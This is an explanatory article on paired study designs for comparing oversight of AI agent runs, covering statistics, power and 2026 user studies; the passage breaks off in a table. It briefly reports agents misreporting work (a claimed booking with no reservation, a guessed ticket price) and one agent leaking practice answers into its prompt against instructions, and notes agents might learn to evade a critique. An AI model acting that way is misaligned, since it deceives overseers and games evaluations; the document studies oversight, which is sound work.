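# Paired within-episode designs for comparing AI oversight conditions

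## What does it mean to judge the same agent episodes under every oversight condition?

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again, sometimes for a hundred steps, before it reports that it has finished. Somebody then has to decide whether to trust the result. That person can read the agent's whole log, have a second AI model list what looks wrong in the log, or inspect only the finished code. A paired within-episode design compares these ways of checking by recording a set of agent runs once and collecting verdicts on the same runs under each one. This prevents one way of checking from appearing better only because its runs were easier.

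### The basic terms

An *agent episode* is one recorded run of an AI agent on one task, including its steps, tool outputs and final result. Many researchers call the record a transcript, trace or trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of things after the run. For example, a booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Someone who reads only the record sees that message, but whether they judge the episode correctly depends on what is in the database.

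The *judge* is the person or AI model that gives a verdict on an episode. The *oversight condition* is what the judge receives, or may do, while judging. The study planned in *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) has three conditions, in which people who review agent-written code will see the code changes alone, the agent's raw log, or evidence extracted from that log. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), the judge is an AI reviewer, and the condition of interest is access to the coding agent's log.

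To score judges, a researcher needs a *reference answer*, the best available verdict on each episode. The quality of these answers varies a lot. Those in *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) are about as reliable as such labels get. Two annotators marked the first decisive error in 102 failed coding runs, and a third person settled disputes. The researchers then corrected the marked step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue from there, and all 30 succeeded. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), annotators did a similar task on much longer runs (156 steps on average), and two annotators of the same run picked the same step only 40.3% of the time. Accept-or-reject verdicts are easier to give than picking out a single step, but experts can disagree about those too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged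 whether agent-made data analyses contained a major error. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

### Why some episodes are harder to judge than others

Longer runs may be harder to judge. *DeFA* (2026) describes an AI method for finding the step at which a run went wrong. On one benchmark, it names the right step in 52.7% of runs overall, 45.8% of those with 11 to 32 steps, and 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. But accuracy does not always fall with length. The method of Wang and colleagues did slightly better on coding runs of 71 steps or more (55.0%) than on runs of 53 to 70 steps (46.7%), and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports no steady relation between length and accuracy on one of its two datasets. Long runs also tend to come from different kinds of task than short ones, so Zhang and colleagues do not attribute their own results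 on length to length itself.

Error rates also vary with the task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise a web-browsing agent. Person and agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when putting a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when working out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent had guessed a ticket price it could not find, and only three of the participants noticed.

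An error may also be hard to see in the log. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-planning run in which the agent, at step 73, recorded a nightly lodging price as the price for two nights. Later steps planned around the figure and checked the budget, and one even corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity costs, but the lodging total stayed wrong to the end. A judge who reads that log sees a lot of careful checking. When the decisive error fell in the first fifth of a run, Wang and colleagues' method located it 19% to 26% of the time, depending on the underlying model, compared with 54% to 57% for errors in the middle of the run. They attribute this to early errors leaving no visible turn from right to wrong, because everything afterwards already depends on them. Consistent with this, 81% of the method's misses pointed to a step later than the true one.

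Except for the counts for the three web-browsing tasks, these figures come from AI methods that search for a faulty step, so they are only a rough guide to how well a person would make a simple accept-or-reject decision. Even so, given these figures, any two small sets of agent runs are unlikely to be equally difficult.

### Forty coding runs and an unlucky draw

Suppose a researcher has 40 recorded runs of a coding agent. Some ended in code with a hidden defect, and the rest are sound. A judge must accept or reject each run. In condition A, the judge sees only the raw log. In condition B, the judge also sees a critique of the log by another AI model. The researcher wants to know whether the critique helps.

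The simplest study is an *independent-groups design*, in which each condition gets its own episodes and its own judges. Twenty runs go to A and the other twenty to B. Suppose the critique has no effect on accuracy. Half of the 40 runs are easy, and judges get them right 90% of the time; the other half are hard, and judges get them right 50% of the time. If B happens to draw 13 easy runs and 7 hard ones, its judges will be right on about 76% of their runs. A gets the remaining 7 easy and 13 hard runs, and its judges will be right on about 64%. The critique will appear to raise accuracy by 12 percentage points because B drew more of the easy runs.

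This is not a freak case. A random split of these 40 runs will be at least that lopsided, in one direction or the other, about one time in nine. Randomisation does make the comparison fair on average over many repetitions of the study, but the researcher has only the one split. (If someone sorts the runs into groups by hand, or by date, even the average may be off.)

In a *paired design*, judges rule on every episode under every condition, and the researcher analyses the differences within episodes. Both conditions now contain all 20 easy runs and all 20 hard ones. The expected accuracy is 70% under each, so the expected difference is correctly zero. The observed difference will rarely be exactly zero because verdicts still vary by chance. How much pairing improves precision depends on how strongly the two verdicts on each run are correlated.

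In their second experiment on agent oversight, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work, with a different set of three tasks for each. Participants recognised wrong results 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The experiment was exploratory, and the researchers note that it was not balanced for tasks. The checklist may well be better, but the errors in its tasks may also have been easier to see, and no analysis of those data can separate the two explanations. In their third experiment, the researchers used the same tasks in both of the conditions they compared.

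### Three forms of pairing

How to get two verdicts on the same run depends on whether they should come from the same judge.

| Form | Who judges each run | How often a judge meets the run | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split assignment | One judge under A, a different judge under B | Once | The two judges differ in skill or strictness, and this passes for an effect of the critique |
| Repeat reading | The same judge under A and under B, with a wait in between | Twice | The judge remembers the run or the earlier verdict |
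| Same-sitting reading | The same judge, first with the log alone and then at once with the critique | Once, with two verdicts | The first verdict shapes the second, and B always comes last |

*Split assignment* lets each judge work under both conditions without reading the same log twice. In the 40-run example, half the judges could take runs 1 to 20 under A and runs 21 to 40 under B, while the other half do the reverse. A strict judge is then strict in both conditions. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *From Watching to Steering*. They showed ten recorded coding-agent runs as either an ordinary text log or a visual map, and asked a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done in each run or where it had gone wrong. They wrote two questionnaires, each containing all ten runs, five per display. The runs shown as text in one questionnaire were shown as maps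 in the other. Twenty participants filled in one questionnaire each, and answered 95% of the questions correctly with the map and 76% with the text. Since every run appeared in both displays, easier runs cannot explain the gap. Split assignment does not rule out carryover, because working with one display may change how a person reads the other even when no episode repeats.

In *repeat reading*, the same judge reviews each episode under every oversight condition, much as each patient in a medical *crossover trial* receives both treatments, one after the other, in random order. This removes differences between judges, as well as differences between runs, from the comparison. However, a judge who found the defect in run 17 last month may remember it when reviewing that run again.

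*Same-sitting reading* requires the least reading of the three, since the judge reads each log only once. It also measures a slightly different effect, which is what a critique adds for someone who has already read the log unaided and committed to an answer. In ordinary use, a judge might open the critique first and skim the rest.

### What the comparison estimates

For the 40 runs, the target of all this can be written down exactly. Let *pᵢ*(A) be the chance that a judge from the study's pool gives the correct verdict on run *i* under condition A, and *pᵢ*(B) the same chance under B. The quantity of interest is the average difference:

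Δ = (1/40) × Σ [*pᵢ*(B) − *pᵢ*(A)], summed over the 40 runs.

A run that is equally hard under both conditions lowers both terms by the same amount, so Δ doesn't change. A run on which the critique is especially useful or misleading does affect Δ, and it should, because that is part of what the critique does. Δ is therefore specific to a set of episodes, and its average changes with the mix of tasks, however carefully the runs are paired. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran six methods for finding faulty steps on the same 1,140 failed runs. Their own method beat a simple one-prompt reading of the log by 36.7 percentage points on software tasks from one benchmark, but by 5.6 points on interactive tasks from another.

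Pairing does not correct errors in the reference answers. If a tenth of the answers are wrong at random, a true difference of ten points will appear as about eight, because the scoring is reversed on those runs. The problem is worse when the same AI model supplies both the critique and the reference answers, because judges who follow the critique are then marked correct for repeating its mistakes.

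The same formula works for time or confidence, and these need not change in step with accuracy. In the third experiment of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new interface raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, but the researchers did not consider this gain meaningful with twelve participants. Average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Confidence rose most, from 3.6 to 4.8, where people had accepted a wrong result, so higher confidence alone would have been a bad reason to recommend the interface.

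Accuracy can be misleading when most runs have no defect. If only ten of the 40 runs had one, a judge who accepted everything would be right 75% of the time. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead uses a score that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. A condition can also just make judges stricter. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of 60 AI-made video advertisements, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see an AI model's findings, and in 26% when the findings were hidden on the same advertisements. Only reference answers can show whether the extra marks were right.

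A larger limit is that the agent finished its 40 runs before any judge looked at them, so the oversight couldn't affect what it did, as it might in real use. An agent that learns from verdicts under condition B is pushed to produce work that survives the critique, which could mean better code or defects the critique misses. A Δ of ten points on old recordings is compatible with either. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study of debates where one AI model defends an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges. They found that dropping the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge, but left open whether rebuttals might be useful during training, when the debaters could learn from them.

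Oversight also involves more than judging finished runs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and measures its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 software developers to identify four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it live, and reviewing the result afterwards. The 40-run comparison covers the last of these. If a developer stops an agent at step 12 and redirects it, the run that would have followed without the intervention never happens, so a second judge can't review it.

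## How much precision does pairing buy?

The gain in precision from pairing can be calculated from the correlation between the two scores that each episode receives.

### The variance with and without pairs

Suppose a study collects n scores under condition A and n under condition B, and a single score has variance σ² under either one. A score can be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, or a mark on a longer scale. If Ā and B̄ are the two average scores, the variance of the difference between them is

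Var(B̄ − Ā) = Var(Ā) + Var(B̄) − 2 Cov(Ā, B̄).

Each average has variance σ²/n. In an independent-groups design, the two sets of scores come from different episodes and different judges, so the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n. In a paired design, the two scores on an episode have correlation ρ, so the covariance of the averages is ρσ²/n and the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n − 2ρσ²/n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

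The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the study's result typically falls from the truth. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the result. At ρ = 0.5, pairing halves the variance and cuts the standard error by 29%. An independent-groups study would need 1/(1 − ρ) times as many scores to be as precise as a paired one. If ρ is zero, pairing n scores per condition doesn't improve precision, and if ρ is negative, pairing reduces it.

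Both designs use 2n judgements, but the independent-groups design needs 2n episodes and 2n reference answers, while pairing needs n of each. Needing fewer reference answers matters when two annotators and a referee have to work through every log to produce one. Needing fewer episodes matters even more when the researcher has only 40 runs in total. Independent groups then get 20 runs each, and the variance is 2σ²/20. Pairing scores all 40 runs under both conditions, which doubles the reading but reduces the variance to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/40. If ρ is not negative, this is at most half the variance with independent groups.

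These formulas treat the runs as a random sample. The Δ defined earlier was an average over 40 particular runs, but a researcher usually wants to know about other runs of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes the same approach to AI benchmarks, treating the questions as a sample from a much larger unseen population.

### How large is the correlation?

Most published values of ρ come from comparisons of AI models that answered the same benchmark questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post introducing Miller's paper, reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. At those values, an unpaired comparison would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many questions as a paired one for the same precision.

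Later work on benchmarks fits that range fairly well. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons among five open-weight models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed 1/(1 − ρ). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used a much larger set of model pairs and offers the rule of thumb that the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's own score. The paired difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and setting this equal to σ² gives ρ = 0.5.

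These correlations measure how much two different models find the same questions hard, not how closely results agree between oversight conditions. The correlation could be higher in an oversight study that keeps the same judge and changes only what the judge sees, or lower if a critique exposes the errors that are hardest to find in the raw log. The 0.3 to 0.7 range is a useful historical benchmark for planning, but a pilot with the actual judges and conditions is better.

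### Which parts of a score cancel

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, sort the variation in data like these by its source. They write about participants who respond to targets such as faces or words, but the scheme fits judges who read agent runs just as well. Apart from the average for its condition, a score has six parts:

- **Episode:** some runs are easier to judge than others.
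- **Judge:** some judges do better than others on everything.
- **Episode by judge:** a judge who knows databases does unusually well on database runs.
- **Episode by condition:** the critique helps more on some runs than on others.
- **Judge by condition:** some judges make better use of the critique than others.
- **Residual:** everything else, including lapses of attention and lucky guesses.

Subtracting one score from another removes any part they share. Split assignment keeps the episode the same, so the episode part cancels. Repeat reading also keeps the judge the same, so the judge and episode-by-judge parts cancel too. The two parts that involve the condition never cancel, because the two scores come from different conditions.

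An invented example shows the size of the gain. Suppose each verdict earns a mark out of 20 for how well it matches the reference answer, and the six variances are 4, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 2. The study has 40 pairs of scores, with new judges for every pair. (For independent groups, a "pair" is just one score from each group.)

| Part of the score | Variance | Independent groups | Split assignment | Repeat reading |
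|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | 4 | remains | cancels | cancels |
| Judge | 1 | remains | remains | cancels |
| Episode by judge | 1 | remains | remains | cancels |
| Episode by condition | 0.5 | remains | remains | remains |
| Judge by condition | 0.25 | remains | remains | remains |
| Residual | 2 | remains | remains | remains |
| Variance of one difference | | 17.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard error with 40 pairs | | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

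Each variance in the bottom half of the table is twice the sum of the parts that remain, since both scores contribute. For split assignment, that is 2 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 2) = 9.5, and the standard error is √(9.5/40) ≈ 0.49. The formula with ρ gives the same numbers. Two scores share 4 of the total variance of 8.75 when different judges give them (ρ ≈ 0.46) and 6 when the same judge gives both (ρ ≈ 0.69).

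If the critique really adds one mark, the independent-groups study has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Split assignment has about an even chance, and repeat reading about three chances in four. To match the precision of repeat reading, split assignment would need 70 runs instead of 40, and independent groups would need 256.

Judd and colleagues point out that putting the same people in both conditions raises problems of order and carryover that putting the same targets in both does not. Here the targets are recorded runs, which don't change between readings. The drop from 17.5 to 9.5 therefore avoids these problems when every verdict comes from a new judge, but the further drop to 5.5 assumes that a judge's first reading does not affect the second.

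Same-sitting reading cancels the same parts of the variance as repeat reading, and probably some of the residual too, because a judge who skimmed step 73 has skimmed it for both verdicts. But judges who stick to their first answer will also produce very similar pairs of scores. The estimated difference between conditions would then be too small, and so would have a small standard error despite being biased.

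It would be unusual for a split-assignment study to use eighty judges who read one run each. Suppose instead that eight judges read ten runs each, five under A and five under B. A generous judge now raises both averages equally, so the judge part cancels over the whole study, though not within any one pair. But the judge-by-condition part counts for more, because only eight people now represent all the ways judges might respond to a critique. With these variances the two changes happen to balance exactly, and the standard error is again 0.49. It would be 0.55 with four judges and 0.45 with twenty.

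In practice, the relative sizes of these parts can differ a lot from the invented figures. Judd and colleagues cite a study by Hönekopp in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces made up 26% of the variance, differences between raters 15%, raters' individual tastes for particular faces 33%, and error 26%. If agent runs behaved like faces, ρ would be 0.26 between two different judges' ratings of the same run and 0.74 between two ratings by the same judge, so most of the benefit would come from using the same person. Whether a patch works is less a matter of taste than whether a face is attractive, so the gap is probably smaller for agent runs, but it would be unwise to assume it is zero.

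### A calculation from real counts

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, the study of AI code reviewers, contains enough detail to calculate ρ for two actual oversight conditions. In one comparison, an AI reviewer examined the same agent-written code with and without an "evidence map", a list of questions to check based on the agent's log. The researchers had 355 reference comments, each describing a problem that a good review should find. Here, each comment takes the place of an episode and scores 1 if the reviewer found the problem and 0 if not.

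| | Found without the map | Missed without the map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with the map | 71 | 58 | 129 |
| Missed with the map | 28 | 198 | 226 |
| Total | 99 | 256 | 355 |

The reviewer found 36.3% of the problems with the map and 27.9% without it, a gain of 8.45 percentage points.

The paired standard error is calculated from a difference for each comment, which is +1 if only the map review found it, −1 if only the other review did, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is (58 − 28)/355 = 0.0845. The average squared difference is (58 + 28)/355 = 0.2423, so the variance is 0.2423 − 0.0845² = 0.2351. Dividing the variance by 355 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.6 points.

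An analyst who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as independent. The variances are 0.363 × 0.637 = 0.231 and 0.279 × 0.721 = 0.201. With 355 comments, their sum of 0.432 gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the gain is 3.4 to 13.5 points with pairing and 1.6 to 15.3 without. An unpaired study would have needed about 650 comments per condition to match the precision of the 355 paired comments.

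The paired variance is 54% of the unpaired one, which puts ρ at about 0.46. Similar counts in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* for five other combinations of coding model and review tool give correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. These correlations are well inside the old range for pairs of models, but they come from one AI reviewer model in one study, and human judges may be quite different.

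### McNemar's test

In the table above, 269 of the 355 comments had the same result in both reviews. They are evidence about how hard the problems were to find, but not about which review was better. McNemar's test, a standard method since 1947, therefore uses only the *discordant pairs*, the items judged correctly under one condition and wrongly under the other.

There are 86 discordant pairs. If the map made no difference, each would be equally likely to favour either review, so the expected split is 43 to 43, with a standard deviation of √86/2, or about 4.6, in each count. The actual split is 58 to 28, and 58 is 15 above the expected count, more than three standard deviations. The usual test statistic is (58 − 28)²/(58 + 28) = 10.5, a value that a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom exceeds with a probability of about 1 in 800.

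With few discordant pairs, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer. Suppose the verdicts differ between conditions on nine of the 40 runs, seven in favour of the critique and two against. That is a gain of 12.5 points, but nine tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. For a split of eight to one, the figure is 4%. With five or fewer discordant pairs, the exact test can't reach the conventional 5% threshold even if every pair favours the same condition.

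In larger samples, the choice of test version rarely matters. Kotawala simulated five tests for paired right-or-wrong data, with 500 items each, and all of them had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. The exact test and one with a continuity correction were slightly conservative, detecting a real difference about 76% of the time, against 79% for the others. On real data, two versions can still give p-values on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. For one pair of models separated by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, the ordinary version gave p = 0.049 and the exact version p = 0.054, which should not be treated as different findings.

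### Comments that share a task

The calculations so far wrongly treat the 355 comments as independent. The comments come from 113 coding tasks, an average of about three per task, and the study itself treats the task as the sampling unit. A map that goes wrong on one task may cause the reviewer to miss every problem there, and a good one may expose several at once. Both standard errors above, 2.6 and 3.5 points, are therefore too small.

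How much too small depends on how similar the differences are within a task. A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average number of items in a cluster and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, runs from 0 for unrelated differences to 1 for identical ones. With m at 3.14 and an ICC of 0.2, the paired standard error would rise from 2.6 to 3.1 points. At 0.5 it would be 3.7, and the interval for the gain would stretch from about 1 to 16 points. If all comments on a task rose and fell together, the standard error would be nearly 4.6 and the interval would include zero. (Tasks with unusually many comments would make matters somewhat worse than this.)

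A researcher who has the task-by-task data can use Miller's formula to calculate the standard error directly from the paired differences. The researcher subtracts the overall average from each difference, adds up the results within each task, and squares each task's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of those squares, divided by the number of comments.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each text passage, Miller found that the correct standard error of a single model's score was about three times the naive one. Even a very low ICC matters when the clusters are big. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro into its 14 subjects and compared models ranked next to each other. For one pair the ICC was only 0.036, but correcting for clustering raised the number of questions needed to tell the two models apart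 reliably from 432 to 13,621.

Researchers can make the same mistake in agent studies when the 40 runs include several attempts at one task. Five attempts to fix the same bug are likely to fail in similar ways, and a critique that identifies the flaw in one will often identify it in the others. Eight tasks with five runs each may therefore provide much less information than 40 tasks with one run each.

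### When pairing gains little

Pairing adds little precision in the 40-run example. Verdicts are correct on 90% of the easy runs and 50% of the hard ones, but this difference in difficulty accounts for only 0.04 of the total variance of 0.21 in right-or-wrong verdicts. The rest is chance variation in individual verdicts, which pairing cannot remove. If the critique has no effect and different judges give the two verdicts, ρ is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19.

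The standard error of the paired comparison is then 9.2 points, against 14.5 points when the 40 runs are split into two groups of 20. Most of that improvement comes from having 80 verdicts instead of 40, since 80 different runs without pairing would have given a standard error of 10.2 points. The paired study would still miss a true gain of 12 points most of the time. The two verdicts on each run would disagree on about 14 of the 40 runs by chance alone.

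Averaging several verdicts per run reduces this kind of noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging also raises the correlation between the scores being compared, so it works well with pairing. Wang estimates that for a typical comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing alone reduces the standard error from 6 points to 4, and adding averaging reduces it to 1 or 2. Collecting extra verdicts takes little effort when the judge is a program, but much more when people have to read a long log ten times.

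Runs that every judge gets right, or every judge gets wrong, are also wasted. If 20 of the 40 runs end in an obvious crash, judges will reject them with or without the critique. Those runs produce no discordant pairs, but the researcher has still paid for the readings and the reference answers. A mixture of very easy and impossible runs can produce a correlation close to 1 and a tiny standard error while leaving almost no run on which a critique could make a difference. In the code-review data, 198 of the 355 problems were missed in both conditions. A high ρ is therefore useful only if the oversight under test could change the judgments on some of the runs.

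Pairing also improves precision less when a condition helps on some episodes and harms on others. The evidence map gained 58 comments and lost 28. If it had gained 30 and lost none, the improvement would still have been 8.45 points, but the paired standard error would have been 1.5 points instead of 2.6. In another of the study's combinations, the map gained 19 comments and lost 16. That net gain of three comments out of 185 is about 1.6 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so it is compatible with no average effect or a modest one in either direction.

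The map may have caused some of the 28 losses, for instance by drawing the reviewer's attention away from those parts of the code. Others may be problems that the reviewer would sometimes find and sometimes miss under identical conditions. One review per condition can't separate the two, but repeated reviews by the same AI model can. This affects what to do next, because more reviews would average out chance differences but not harm to a particular kind of run.

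### How many runs a study needs

The usual planning target is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of pairs required is approximately

n = 7.85 × σ_D² / δ²,

where δ is the effect and σ_D² is the variance of the difference within a pair, equal to 2σ²(1 − ρ) when both conditions have the same variance. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

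For runs like the 40 in the example, σ_D² is 0.34, and detecting a ten-point effect takes about 270 paired runs. Independent groups would take about 330 runs per condition, or 660 in total, each with its own reference answer. Pairing therefore reduces the number of runs by almost 60% and the number of judgements by less than a fifth. Detecting a five-point effect would take four times as many runs, reference answers and judgements under either design, because the required sample size grows with the square of the precision.

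Kotawala warns that several common power calculators base their sample size on the variance of one condition only, so multiplying that figure by (1 − ρ) to allow for pairing gives about half the number required. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with ρ at 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 items when 1,028 are needed. Calculating the sample size from the variance of the differences avoids the error.

### Why more judges cannot make up for too few runs

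When runs are scarce, recruiting more judges helps only up to a point. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, showed that when the same people respond to the same set of stimuli, power typically levels off below 100% as the number of people grows. The maximum depends on the stimuli and can be low.

The six variances explain why. Under split assignment, as the number of judges per run grows without limit, the differences between judges and the luck in single verdicts average out. The episode part has already cancelled, so only the episode-by-condition part remains. Its variance stays at 2 × 0.5/n because extra judges provide no information about how the critique would perform on runs outside the study. The standard error therefore can't fall below 0.16 with 40 runs or 0.35 with eight. The eight-run limit is hardly better than the 0.37 that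 40 judges achieved by reading 40 runs twice. Even with unlimited judges, a study of eight runs would detect a true effect of one mark only about two times in three.

Without pairing, the minimum standard error is much higher because variation between episodes does not cancel. Two separate groups of 40 runs would leave a standard error of at least 0.47, however many judges read them. Split assignment gives a standard error of 0.49 with two readings of each run.

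Psychologists have often overlooked this. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets. The study of visual maps for coding-agent runs described earlier also used few runs, with ten runs and 20 participants.

The limit applies to conclusions about runs in general. If a company cares only about eight particular runs, such as eight incidents it has to explain, then the variation between those runs is part of what it wants to measure, and enough judges will answer its question. People rarely compare oversight conditions for that purpose.

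A similar limit applies to judges. Having four people read thousands of runs shows precisely how those four respond to a critique, but the extra runs don't shrink the judge-by-condition part of the standard error. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, found the same pattern in data from 504 people playing a gambling task. Raising the number of trials per person from 5 to 40 halved the number of people needed, from 400 to 200, with no loss of power. With 200 people, going from 40 trials to 100 added little power.

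Judges' time is usually the tightest limit, and spreading judges over more runs is often the best use of it. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who can each give 15 responses. If everyone responds to the same set, the study covers 15 targets. Three groups of ten with separate sets would cover 45, and a separate set for each person would cover 450. For the same number of responses, the design with more targets has more statistical power. In an oversight study, each added run also needs a reference answer, so the better design depends on whether another reading or another reference answer is harder to get.

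## How have studies with human judges paired agent episodes?

Researchers have so far paired agent runs mainly to test new interfaces for reading them. Three studies from 2026 compared a new interface with an existing one, using a total of 40 people and 22 recorded runs, which is small compared with the sample-size calculations above. All three used split assignment, in which nobody read the same run twice and every run had readers under both interfaces.

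### Who read which runs

Yan and colleagues compared a text log with a visual map. They recruited 20 people who had used coding agents and randomly assigned each to one of the two questionnaires. The recordings were excerpts from real coding sessions.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, used fewer participants and showed them whole runs, which had lasted 19 to 40 minutes. AgentGUI is a program for watching and steering several agents at once. The researchers compared it with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent they had recorded. In two of the four runs, the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other two it tried to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Each of the eight participants read one run of each kind, one in AgentGUI and one in the dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. Four participants began with AgentGUI, and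 two people read each run in each interface.

Only the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to accept or reject an agent's result. Twelve employees of a technology company judged eight finished runs of a web-browsing agent. The researchers divided the runs into two sets of four, each with two right answers and two wrong ones. In one wrong answer, the agent put the saving from annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art at $195 instead of $265. Participants judged one set with an interface that listed the agent's steps, and the other with a redesigned version. The redesign added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. The researchers balanced the sets and the order of the interfaces, so each run received six verdicts under each interface.

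Subtracting a person's score under one interface from their score under the other removes the effect of that person's general ability but not of the runs' difficulty, because the person read different runs under each interface. One of Zhao and colleagues' participants might have been slower in the dashboard only because the dashboard run was harder. But other participants read that same run in AgentGUI, so the difference in difficulty cancels out when the researchers average over everyone, though it still makes the individual score differences more spread out.

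An analysis can remove the extra spread that comes from some runs being harder to check than others. In *HANSEL* (2026), a study of a tool that displays the web pages behind an agent's answer, 14 people checked the same eight web-agent runs and switched interfaces after every run. The statistical model includes a separate term for each run to account for its average difficulty when estimating the effect of the interface.

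Some studies use the same runs in both conditions but different judges. In *AgentStepper* (2026), two groups of six people read the same failed runs to find two bugs in the agents' own programs. One group used a new debugger and the other read the log files. The researchers excluded one debugger user who already knew the agents. For each bug, three of the remaining five debugger users found it, compared with one of the six log readers. The researchers report both differences as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives p = 0.24 for each bug. They matched the groups for background, but nobody worked under both conditions, so one or two unusually able people could account for much of the gap.

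Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, instead used the same judges in every condition. Twenty people each saw three different failed runs, each explained in a different way. Among the technical participants, average accuracy in identifying the cause was 42% with the raw log and 89% with a structured explanation. Joshi randomised the order of the conditions but does not report rotating the failures between them, so the failures shown with the structured explanation may themselves have been easier to understand.

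### Faster answers, and what the questions asked

The clearest results concern speed. Yan and colleagues' participants took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with the map and 99.7 seconds with the text log. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the participants' time differences by size and compares the rank totals in favour of each display. Their statistic of 3.92 is the highest possible with 20 participants, so every participant was faster with the map.

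Zhao and colleagues' participants averaged 90 seconds per question in AgentGUI and 145 in the dashboard. If the interface made no difference, each person's difference in time could equally well have had the opposite sign. Eight people give 256 combinations of signs, and only six produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction (p = 0.023). For questions about how the agent had spent its time, only two combinations did, which is the minimum and occurs only when all eight differences have the same sign.

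Accuracy also rose in both studies. In Yan and colleagues' study, 95 of 100 answers were correct with the map and 76 of 100 with the text log. In Zhao and colleagues' study, accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). That gap is partly due to one person who scored 50% with the dashboard, where the other seven averaged about 84%.

Split assignment means that easier runs can't explain these gains, but the choice of questions could. AgentGUI charts how the agent spent its time, while dashboard users have to work this out from the times of individual messages. People answered the questions on this topic 59 seconds faster in AgentGUI. Yan and colleagues' map marks failed steps in red, and some of their questions were about where a run had gone wrong. These features help someone who needs that information, but different questions about the same runs could have produced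 a smaller gain, or none.

Oversight also involves more than looking up facts. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the agent wrote the answers to the practice questions into its final prompt, against its instructions. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. A supervisor would want to notice that the agent had done this. The study's questions asked about the agent's overall activity, use of time, files, terminal commands and debugging, and the quiz included hints on where to look. A person could answer such questions quickly and still trust the prompt.

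The questions also need reliable answers. After the study, Zhao and colleagues discovered that one question had no correct answer and dropped it for everyone. They also accepted a second defensible answer to each of two others. Mistakes like these do less damage when both interfaces share the same questions, because the wrong marking applies to both, but they still hide part of any real difference between the interfaces.

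### Why twelve people could not settle the accuracy question

The rise from 73% to 77% in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study amounts to two verdicts. Participants gave 48 verdicts with each interface, and 35 were correct with the step list and 37 with the redesign. The published averages also allow a breakdown by type of run:

| | Step list | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
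| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
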